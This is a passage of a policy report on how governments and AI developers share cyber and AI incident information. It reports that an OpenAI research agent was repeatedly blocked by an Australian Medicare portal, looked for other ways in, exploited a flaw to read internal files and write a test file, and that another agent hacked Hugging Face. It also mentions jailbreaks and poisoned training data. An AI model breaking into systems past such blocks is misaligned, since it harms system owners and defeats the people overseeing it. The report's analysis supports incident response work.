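China has ordinary defensive reasons for such a rule. A ministry that hears about flaws early can warn power stations and check that companies are working on a fix. The restriction on early publication also resembles what response teams elsewhere ask of researchers. The EU now requires manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities even faster, with a first warning within 24 hours. But the EU rule covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while China's also covers flaws that attackers may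 not know about yet, which are much more valuable to a government that wants to break into foreign networks.

Critics believe the reports reach Chinese hackers. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the reports' official route from the ministry's database to CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. They found that CNCERT/CC's partners included the Beijing branch of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft had suggested that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws.

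Neither finding shows that a particular report led to an attack. Cary and Del Rosso showed that spies could receive the reports. Microsoft's argument depends largely on timing, and Chinese hackers could have found more flaws themselves. But outsiders could rarely prove a link even if it existed. A foreign company with engineers in China has to decide without that proof, and it has good reason to treat any flaw it has reported as known to the Chinese government.

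Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation about the Log4Shell flaw, as responders everywhere would have wanted. Droz says the company then got into serious trouble with the Chinese government for not telling the government first. Chinese media reported in December 2021 that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. Other Chinese companies might reasonably conclude that it is safer to tell the ministry before, or at the same time as, a foreign maker.

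Spies outside China also want to know about flaws. Britain and the United States each have a published process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret. Those processes mainly cover flaws that the government itself has found or obtained, while China's rule requires companies to report theirs to the government.

### Response teams inside intelligence agencies

Morgus and colleagues advised against putting a national team inside an intelligence agency, but several governments have done so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, since 2016. Droz considers this a mistake because GCHQ had hacked the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom. News of the hack broke about three years before the centre opened, and a Belgian analyst might hesitate to send the centre a list of weak points in Belgian networks.

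Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have all put their national cyber centres in signals intelligence agencies. The American agency, CISA, is civilian.

The Traffic Light Protocol does not solve this problem. Even if a report is marked AMBER+STRICT, an analyst on the spying side of the same agency might claim a need to know. The sender can add a caveat limiting the report to the response team, but cannot check whether the agency obeys it.

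Placing a team inside an intelligence agency also has advantages, because the team may learn about attacks that a civilian team would miss, and close allies value those warnings. Britain's centre regularly joins allied advisories, so its position has not stopped allies from working with it. That position probably makes cooperation easier with countries that already trust British intelligence and harder with everyone else. Dominioni and Hinkel list close ties to the defence sector as a possible cause of distrust even among teams in the same country.

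### Should response teams stay neutral?

People who supported excluding Russian organisations in 2022 could cite trust as well as the law. CENTR, an association of European internet domain registries, suspended its Russian member five days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine's registry was also a member, and CENTR (2022) said it had to safeguard trust in a community whose main purpose was to share knowledge. Similarly, a Ukrainian response team might not want to describe an attack on Ukraine's power grid on a FIRST mailing list that included Russian teams, because Russian security services could order even honest members of those teams to pass the details on.

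Some supporters also thought that neutrality was wrong in itself. *War and the internet*, an article from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, argues that neutrality was no longer an option and that the internet industry had to contribute to sanctions. Its writer had signed *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022), an open letter that proposed a shared list of addresses used by Russia's military and propaganda sites, which network operators could choose to block.

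Droz signed that letter too, in a personal capacity. Signing it was consistent with his objection to FIRST's suspensions, because a block on a military website targets the government waging the war, while a suspended response team may be protecting a bank or a hospital. The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, went further. It wanted politics kept entirely out of running the internet, including its security systems, and feared that political decisions would split the network along national lines.

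The practical case against exclusion is that Russian networks are still connected to everyone else's. Criminals can attack a French company from a hacked server in Russia, and someone there has to clean up the server. Droz also argues that Kaspersky is the only serious antivirus company that investigates American state hackers, so other countries may learn less about those attacks without it. He admits that he trusts Russian responders less than German or British ones, but he still wants to be able to call them.

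The Asia-Pacific network, APCERT, has kept rivals together so far. According to Digital Watch, APCERT's secretariat told the 2023 panel that teams from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau take part as equals, and that preserving this balance had become more important than ever. Koichiro Komiyama of Japan's national team described response teams cooperating within political groupings, such as NATO and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia. These groupings may help teams already on the same side, but they can't replace a link between the two sides.

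Suspension from FIRST cuts off a team's access to both details of how Ukraine detects intruders and lists of infected computers in Russia, though the case for withholding the detection details is much stronger. Governments could reduce the damage by exempting basic warnings and clean-up requests from sanctions, much as the United States did for reports to Huawei about Huawei's products. FIRST could then exclude suspended teams from its private discussions while its members kept sending them lists of infected machines.

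## How did governments learn of two AI events in 2026?

Sharing can also fail between allies. In June 2026 a program run by an American company broke into a government website in Australia, a close US ally, and almost 12 weeks passed before anyone told the Australians. Later that year two American companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which told Britain's cyber agency, and then the companies announced the findings.

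The first event was both an AI incident and a cyber incident. The second was a discovery by researchers, not an incident, and no one has reported its use in an attack. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took part in both, so the contrast can't come simply from one company being more careful than another.

### What the agent did in the Medicare portal

The program was an AI agent, software that works through a task on its own, for example by searching websites and writing code. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into medical spending. They were using an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

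According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal, and anyone can download figures from it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the portal blocked the agent repeatedly and that the agent looked for other ways in (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and to obtain a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back.

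OpenAI and the Australian government both say there is no evidence that the agent reached personal records. At first they seemed to disagree about whether it had changed anything. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server, while Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's public account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But OpenAI had told Services Australia about a test file two weeks earlier, in an email that was not yet public. The two accounts are therefore closer than they first seemed, although Albanese mentioned several files and the email mentioned one.

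*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three government systems besides the Medicare portal were potentially compromised. OpenAI later apologised for unauthorised access to "Australian government websites".

### Who knew, and when

In November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the news spread. The table combines Information Age's timeline of these messages with Albanese's account. The entry for 22 September is from The Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). All dates are Australian.

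| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
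| End of that week | The agency tells its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it |
| 22 September | The agency contacts OpenAI for details for the first time |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the break-in |

In US time, the agent got in on 18 June and OpenAI sent the email on 9 September. The delay was 83 days, whether counted in US or Australian dates. The widely reported figure of 84 days counts from the US date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

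For the first 54 of those days, nobody seems to have known about the break-in. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after another of its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company. Services Australia had not noticed it. A security researcher quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) thought the main lesson was how slowly both sides detected the break-in.

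OpenAI is responsible for the other 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister. Marles said Altman had not mentioned the break-in, though Altman may not have known about it yet.

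The email went to an address where the public can send security tip-offs, and OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability". That was accurate but incomplete, because the portal had a flaw that needed fixing and the agent had also exploited it. Services Australia's page for such tips, *Report a cyber security system risk*, says it is not for reporting cyber-attacks and directs people to a form on the Australian Signals Directorate's website for that. The page also asks people not to try to get into the agency's systems.

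OpenAI had in effect reported a break-in as a bug, and Services Australia at first treated it as one. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, so the email waited for nearly 36 hours. After a weekend, they spent two days confirming that the flaw existed. The response might have been quicker if OpenAI had told the directorate that someone had already been inside the server, but the emails aren't enough to prove that.

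The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the country's signals intelligence agency and includes its national cyber centre. It heard about the break-in five days after OpenAI sent its email and four days after someone first read it. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out after nine days. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but Services Australia took 12 days to contact the company for details. Albanese had good reason to complain about OpenAI's delay, but his own government's delay, though shorter, came after OpenAI had emailed it the facts.

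Albanese's account of how the news reached Australia mentions no American agency. OpenAI wrote directly to the body that ran the portal, and that body told ASD. In the Hugging Face case, where the victim was American, someone alerted the FBI. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed that attack only well after the FBI was alerted. None of these accounts mentions the FBI or any other American body warning Australia that OpenAI's agents might have broken in elsewhere. Based on the dates above, OpenAI could not have given such a warning before August.

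### Australia's response

Albanese spoke to Altman before the announcement and told him that the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. He set up a taskforce, led by his own department, to review whether the government's procedures suited AI-related cyber incidents. Its members include ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, some of which are themselves under review. The government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to bring in the federal police.

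The tabled messages show that government staff were also worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before ministers were ready. Two organisations that both hold embarrassing news need to agree on when to release it, and the government and OpenAI had been in contact for only a couple of days.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident". Albanese had softened his tone by then. He told reporters that the company had been constructive and open since the news came out, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

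On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The EU's 24-hour early warning rests on the same idea. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately and send regular updates. He also said the company would support laws that made reporting compulsory. OpenAI was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

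Immediate notification helps only after a company has noticed a problem, and in this case detection took longer than everything else. Kwon's promise to monitor new models more closely during training therefore matters at least as much as the promise to write sooner.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave evidence to the same inquiry. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it had found no case of its systems accessing Australian government websites without authorisation, and that it would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". That timeframe is a statement of intent, since by his account the company had no Australian case to report.

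The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the break-in has strengthened its argument for it.

### A weakness in the mathematics

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and lets a computer check who sent a message. The weaknesses have always existed, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public.

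In ordinary cyber reporting terms, this is closest to a vulnerability, but no manufacturer can simply patch it. Organisations have to replace the affected methods. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which experts designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, already exist. The companies say these standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

Both companies reported to the US government "promptly", by their own description, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

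The American government spoke first, on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but a joint statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Readers had to infer that both can be true, since a flaw may matter greatly to a defence ministry and hardly at all to someone checking a bank balance.

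Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that many people understandably thought the two announcements were about the same thing, and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

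Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use and had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". The Traffic Light Protocol likewise leaves decisions about disclosure to the originator.

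*Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also backed the NSA's assessment. The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately, but the British centre kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse stressed that this deadline was not optional. Martin's report doesn't date the American briefing, so Britain may have had weeks or only hours to consider its position.

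The joint statement mentions no government other than the American one, though the weaknesses presumably affect computers everywhere. A country without a close intelligence relationship with the United States could read the public notices, which recommended adopting the new standards but did not identify which of its old systems were at risk. It could follow that advice without the detail, but a small national team with money to replace only some of its systems this year would want to know which to replace first.

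The companies can reasonably defend their secrecy, because naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look. They also concede that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so secrecy may only delay others from finding the same weaknesses.

### Why were the two handled so differently?

Anthropic chose whom to tell largely by how much harm the details could do. It had openly published earlier cryptographic findings, as in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). That paper reports a finding that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in real use. Anthropic kept the later findings secret when they concerned cryptography that people rely on.

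That explains the secrecy, but not why OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare incident. A flaw in a statistics portal is not very sensitive, and only one agency needed to know about it. Telling that agency early posed little risk to anyone except OpenAI.

Embarrassment may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI was reporting that its own model had broken into a foreign government's server, and the possibility of a police referral came up as soon as the news was out. In the cryptography case, by contrast, the companies could present themselves as having warned defenders early. Still, OpenAI was not determined to hide the break-in, since it told Services Australia about an intrusion that the agency had not detected and might never have detected.

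The lack of a channel is only part of the explanation. The two American companies already had a working relationship with their own government. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said they had committed themselves to acting responsibly in an agreement he called the White House Accord. The US government could then pass the news to Britain by a route that the two countries' intelligence agencies already used for secrets. But Australia is in the Five Eyes too, and the NSA could presumably have warned ASD just as easily. The allied channel existed in June, but nobody with the information used it.

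OpenAI had contacts in Australia, since its chief executive was meeting the acting prime minister. But it seems to have lacked an agreed place to send this sort of report, and staff who knew that a break-in should be reported to ASD and not to a mailbox for tips. The victim was also foreign, whereas in the cryptography case the company's own government was exposed to the weaknesses and was the obvious one to tell first.

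OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in 29 days after finding it. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the same figure for the cryptography discoveries, because the companies are withholding the dates and "promptly" could mean two days or four weeks. They say only that they made the discoveries in recent months. OpenAI may have reported its discovery faster because of what had gone wrong with Australia, but only if it made the discovery after the hearing in Sydney.

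The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. A better comparison would be an agent breaking into an American government website, which would be just as embarrassing but have an American victim. The Hugging Face attack is the closest to this among the events here, but OpenAI didn't notice it until after somebody had alerted the FBI, so it never had to decide whom to tell first.

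## What has been built or proposed for sharing AI incidents on the cyber model?

Several schemes for sharing information about AI security draw on cyber practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs one in which OpenAI and five other developers have agreed to exchange such information. That agreement was already in place when OpenAI sent its report on the Medicare break-in to a public mailbox. The schemes now in use deal mostly with flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, and none gives governments a regular way to tell one another about harm an AI system has caused.

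| Arrangement | What people share | Who receives it | Protection | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, from CISA's partnership with industry, the JCDC | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | CISA, which can warn companies and foreign partners | TLP labels and the US law of 2015, while it is in force | Yes, but without public figures |
| AI Security Incident Response Team at the CERT Coordination Center | Flaws in AI software and models | The makers, then the public | Confidentiality until publication | Yes |
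| FIRST's special interest group on AI security | Experience and guidance | People in the group | FIRST's usual rules | Yes, but not as a reporting channel |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six AI developers | An agreement that limits how they may use it | Yes, since 2025 |

### Cyber teams take on AI

CISA published its playbook in January 2025, after two exercises in which companies and government agencies responded to simulated attacks on AI systems. Sharing is voluntary, but the playbook tells companies that build or use AI what to send the agency when they discover an attack or a flaw, and what the agency will do with the information.

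The playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is close to the ordinary cyber one, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) reuses it. It covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information on them. It therefore includes the theft of a model, but not a case where a chatbot that nobody has tampered with encourages a user's delusions.

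Specialists still referred to the JCDC and its playbook in 2026. In May, Raunak and Cihon of NIST, the US standards institute, used the playbook's definition as their starting point. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) named the JCDC as something that new channels between AI companies and government could build on. These references don't show that companies send the JCDC many AI cases.

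The CERT Coordination Center started its AI team in 2023. The team handles AI flaws much as the centre handles other software flaws, by receiving a report, contacting the makers, and normally giving them 45 days before it publishes. In April 2025 the centre published a note on two "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules. They worked on chatbots from several competing companies, so somebody had to contact every company, a job the centre has done for ordinary software since the 1990s. But a jailbreak is harder to fix than most software flaws, because a company that blocks one wording may leave many others that work.

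FIRST's group on AI security lets responders compare experience and write guidance. An AI company's security team can also join FIRST and use the same directory and mailing lists as other members, which helps if someone breaks into the company. These are less useful to the staff who study how the company's models behave, who usually aren't on the security team and have no counterparts at most national CSIRTs.

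### What six developers tell one another

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they may share, which includes information that would be familiar to any cyber response team. They can describe flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, and exchange information about people trying to steal or manipulate their models, including indicators of compromise.

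The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, attack computers or act on its own. These have no close counterpart in cyber reporting, where vulnerability reports describe how a product can fail rather than what it can do when it works.

Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, they may test their own models against a newly reported attack or plan how to respond to it. They may also create artificial training data from the information, but only to close known safety gaps. The Traffic Light Protocol has no such rules. The Forum needs them because the recipients are competitors, and one company's warning about what its new model can do might help another build the same capability. The Forum also had to ensure that the exchange complied with competition law.

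The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with specific improvements at member companies. It gives no examples or count of reports in the brief, so outsiders can't check these claims. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge the Forum's work but see gaps in participation, security coverage, and support for day-to-day operations.

Governments are the most obvious group left out of the Forum's information sharing. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring whether and how to share with them. If one member's agent broke into a foreign government's website, the member could tell the other five members under "capabilities of concern", but that government might not be told.

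### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's brief, published on 12 May 2026, argues that people often confuse three activities and then design systems that do none of them well.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
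| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities see what is going wrong | To contain the damage and recover |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments | Regulators and other oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and those affected |

Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets its model to write working malware. Warning other developers about the prompt is information sharing. If criminals have already used the prompt and the damage passes a legal threshold, the developer has to report the incident to an authority. Closing the criminals' accounts and retraining the model are part of the response.

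The Forum wants near misses and minor incidents to be shared voluntarily, so that authorities don't receive more reports than they can read. Under NIS2, by contrast, the same national team may receive both mandatory and voluntary reports.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing information triggers a duty to report it. The 2015 American law addressed the same fear. Another warning is that a reporting law doesn't by itself create anyone able to act on the reports. The failed Conficker clean-up supports this.

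The Forum's advice on deadlines is more self-interested. It says they should leave time for thorough analysis, and its members are among the companies that would have to meet them. A deadline for a full explanation can be too short, so a law can require a brief warning first and the analysis later, as NIS2 does. OpenAI, a Forum member, has accepted that it should not have waited to finish investigating the Medicare break-in.

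Two days after publishing the brief, the Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop that it is not involved in compulsory reporting. Its scheme can therefore complement a government's reporting system but not replace it.

### NIST's two workstreams

At that workshop, on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon explained how NIST planned to carry out a task from the US government's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, good practice and equipment for incident response teams take account of AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the gear a team takes to a victim's premises.

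NIST planned to start with two tasks. It would update its cyber guidance to cover attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, stolen models, poisoned training data and break-ins at the cloud services that run the models. It would also recommend how to respond when an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Raunak and Cihon's examples include help with building a bioweapon, false answers, a model that exploits loopholes in its instructions, and flattery that reinforces a user's delusions.

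The difference is whether the AI system is the target or the cause, but this is hard to apply in some cases. If a government's hackers use accounts at an AI company to attack a power grid, Raunak and Cihon class this as misuse, because nobody has compromised the AI system. But the grid's operator would treat it as a cyber-attack and call its national CSIRT. Raunak and Cihon classify the theft of a model as an attack on AI, but they classify distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing one's answers, as misuse if the aim is an uncensored copy. The developer has lost something valuable in both cases, and the same staff would probably investigate.

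In May both workstreams were still plans. Raunak and Cihon were asking the audience whether AI incidents differ from other incidents, and whether existing guidance was good enough. They listed seven resources to look at, including a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute and Carnegie Mellon's work on documenting incidents. Better guidance would help teams in different countries describe a case in the same way, but neither workstream would create a place to send those descriptions.

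### Would an AI information centre be worth the effort?

Many industries, including banks, energy companies and hospitals in the United States, have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which competing companies warn one another about attacks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC on AI security. A year later, Gekker and colleagues were still recommending that someone set up this center or an equivalent body.

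They want it to handle incidents, near misses, flaws and lessons from past cases, and to serve AI developers, large users of AI and government agencies. It would remove sensitive details from reports, give some members more access than others, and perhaps charge fees. Companies would need legal protection when they share in good faith. Gekker and colleagues also prefer to extend the STIX format and the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques to cover AI rather than invent new ones. They stress speed, because a flaw found today may not matter in a few months, when newer models have replaced the one that had it.

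"Information and incident sharing" came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness in their ranking of priorities for AI security. The ranking comes from a small group of experts, not a survey of the whole field. The researchers invited 30 people to early interviews and spoke to five. Next, 14 people from industry, government and civil society attended a workshop, where they proposed projects and scored their importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts. The cost-effectiveness of a project was then

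average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, on the assumption that all the efforts in an area contribute equally. Participants scored importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. If one of the 14 participants changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average would rise by about 6.4 points, or by more if some people had skipped the question. The top-ranked project, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, beat the second by 0.14 points.

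The heading also combines three projects that the experts had scored separately.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments pass intelligence about threats to AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| An ISAC for AI, or another body for sharing information | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Intelligence for AI companies ranked second in importance. The protocols ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, up from seventh after the researchers removed a project that appeared in both lists. An ISAC ranked seventh in importance, but its cost-effectiveness score was about a seventh of the protocols'. The experts apparently thought that writing down how to share incidents was a good use of limited effort, but either were much less sure about building an organisation to do it or knew that others were already trying. None of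 the three projects is mainly about one government informing another about incidents.

Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. They disclosed that some recommendations, such as more auditing, could bring the company business. They didn't list incident sharing among these, so the small sample is a stronger reason to doubt incident sharing's ranking than this conflict of interest is.

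### When should an AI incident go abroad?

Most AI incidents don't need a foreign government's help, and if a country reported every wrong answer from a chatbot, other countries would soon stop reading its reports. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a test for identifying the incidents that do need such help. Most of the group belong to a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance non-profit.

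Twenty-seven possible criteria came from comparing the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI with SB 53, a Californian law that makes developers report critical safety incidents, and from looking at how other fields raise the alarm, including nuclear safety, public health, aviation, banking and the EU's two cyber networks. The list was cut to eight by asking whether each criterion mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and would work with the information people are likely to have.

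An assessor goes through the questions in order.

| Question | What the assessor needs to know |
|---|---|
| 1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | What the system did, and how sure investigators are |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | What it was for, in case a government excludes military systems, for example |
| 3. Has the system given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen a dangerous model, or has a developer lost control of one? | The developer's own records; proof of harm is unnecessary |
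| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Similar cases at other developers, in comparable form |
| 5. Has it caused severe harm of a recognised kind? | What happened to the victims |
| 6. Does stopping the spread require other countries? | Where else people use the system, or products that depend on it |
| 7. Will permanent damage affect other countries? | What nobody can repair, and who depends on it |
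| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that others may share? | The cause, and which other systems have it |

A yes to question 3 leads straight to escalation, an attempt to mobilise other countries. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* explains that there may be little time to intervene in such cases, and that nobody can see the whole chain of events. For instance, a developer may know that a thief has copied its model, but not what the thief is doing with it. For question 5, the harm must reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale. A near miss that satisfies question 8 leads to an alert, which offers information or support without full mobilisation.

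For Question 7, the most technical, Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. They score each stage with *D*, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If the developer can't regain control, *D* is 1 for that stage and the two after it. Nobody knows the true values on the first day, so assessors use the worst value that fits the evidence and lower it later if they can. This avoids treating an incident as minor while it might not be.

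They illustrate the stages with the Pravda network, more than 280 websites that spread Russian propaganda and feed it into the data used to train AI models. Companies can block the sites they know about, but new ones appear. No single organisation controls all the models trained on the material, and retraining them would be extremely expensive. The damage to public trust could last even longer.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents, varying the details of each to see when the outcome changed. Five led to escalation, including the propaganda case and a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts, one of them about an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They discarded the other three. In one of those, OpenAI had allegedly not told the authorities about violent conversations with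 a user who later carried out a school shooting. The AI system could have helped to detect the danger, but they judged that it had not helped to cause the attack. Another assessor might well disagree, and the researchers accept that such judgements vary. A test on ten incidents that they chose themselves can expose weak points in the criteria, but it can't show how often governments would use them.

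The tests were more useful for showing who has the information. Developers usually see the first signs of danger but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report them. People who could judge the harm may never learn what caused it. If a law requires reports only once harm is confirmed, a developer may see a theft and not have to report it, while the victims don't know it took place. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

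Patterns are even harder to detect. A company may see a few hundred of its users developing delusions and consider each case minor, without knowing that its competitors see the same thing. Spotting the pattern would take shared definitions, compatible records and an agreement to pool the data. Pooled data would still have missed the Russian campaigns, which left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them. The assessor therefore needs contacts both inside and outside the AI industry.

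Gomez and Machado suggest that governments start by walking through realistic cases and asking who could see what at each point. They also want measurable proxies for legal terms, because few people can quickly decide whether an incident has infringed a fundamental right.

### Who would answer the call?

The criteria help someone decide whether to involve other countries, but Gomez and colleagues don't specify which institutions should make and receive the call. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, proposes diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts who already know one another, partly modelled on the cybersecurity community. It compares them to the "red phones" of the Cold War. It also proposes that AI companies build crisis coordination into their existing industry bodies, since the companies hold most of the relevant data. A network of experts would need far more regular contact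 than a crisis line.

In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, had already proposed a single US government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous new AI capabilities. Developers and outside researchers would report their findings to the clearinghouse, which would alert the agencies best placed to prepare defences, much as a coordinator does with software flaws. News of the cryptographic weaknesses passed through the US government in a similar way in 2026.

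## Which features of CERT sharing would work for AI incidents?

A contact directory, staged deadlines and joint exercises would work for many AI incidents with few changes. Labels, vetted membership, common formats and the separation of responders from regulators would need more adaptation, because each relies on a condition that AI only partly meets.

| Feature | What made it work in cyber | Does AI meet that condition? |
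|---|---|---|
| Contact directory | Somebody keeps checking the entries, and the people listed can act | Yes, if governments and developers both list a staffed number |
| Originator-set labels | The sender usually wants defenders to act on the report | Partly, because the sender may have caused the incident |
| Vetted membership | Teams have worked together and expect to need one another again | Partly, because a few developers hold most of the information |
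| Staged deadlines | Somebody notices an event at a particular moment | Yes for sudden events, no for slow harm |
| Responders separate from regulators | A victim can ask for help without inviting a penalty | It depends on laws that governments are still planning |
| Common formats | Records hold small facts that any computer can check | Yes for an agent's traces on a network, mostly no for a model's behaviour |
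| Joint exercises | The people who practise are the people who would respond | Yes, if developers take part |

### How do AI incidents differ?

When a national team shares the address of a criminal's server, every network that receives the address can block it. Few recipients of an AI incident report can do as much. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, a government can warn people or ask the developer to withdraw the model, but usually only the developer can retrain it or change its safeguards. Calling the developer may therefore achieve more than warning 145 national teams. If people have been allowed to download the model, though, even the developer can't fix their copies.

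AI agents are a partial exception, because an agent that breaks into a website leaves ordinary traces there. Services Australia could repair its Medicare portal without OpenAI's help, and other agencies could search their records for the same visitor.

Any country with a computer network has cyber incidents to report, but there are few AI developers. Gekker and colleagues point out that a small number of companies hold much of the most critical knowledge about AI security. Those companies are based in only a few countries, so most governments would receive many more developer reports than they could send.

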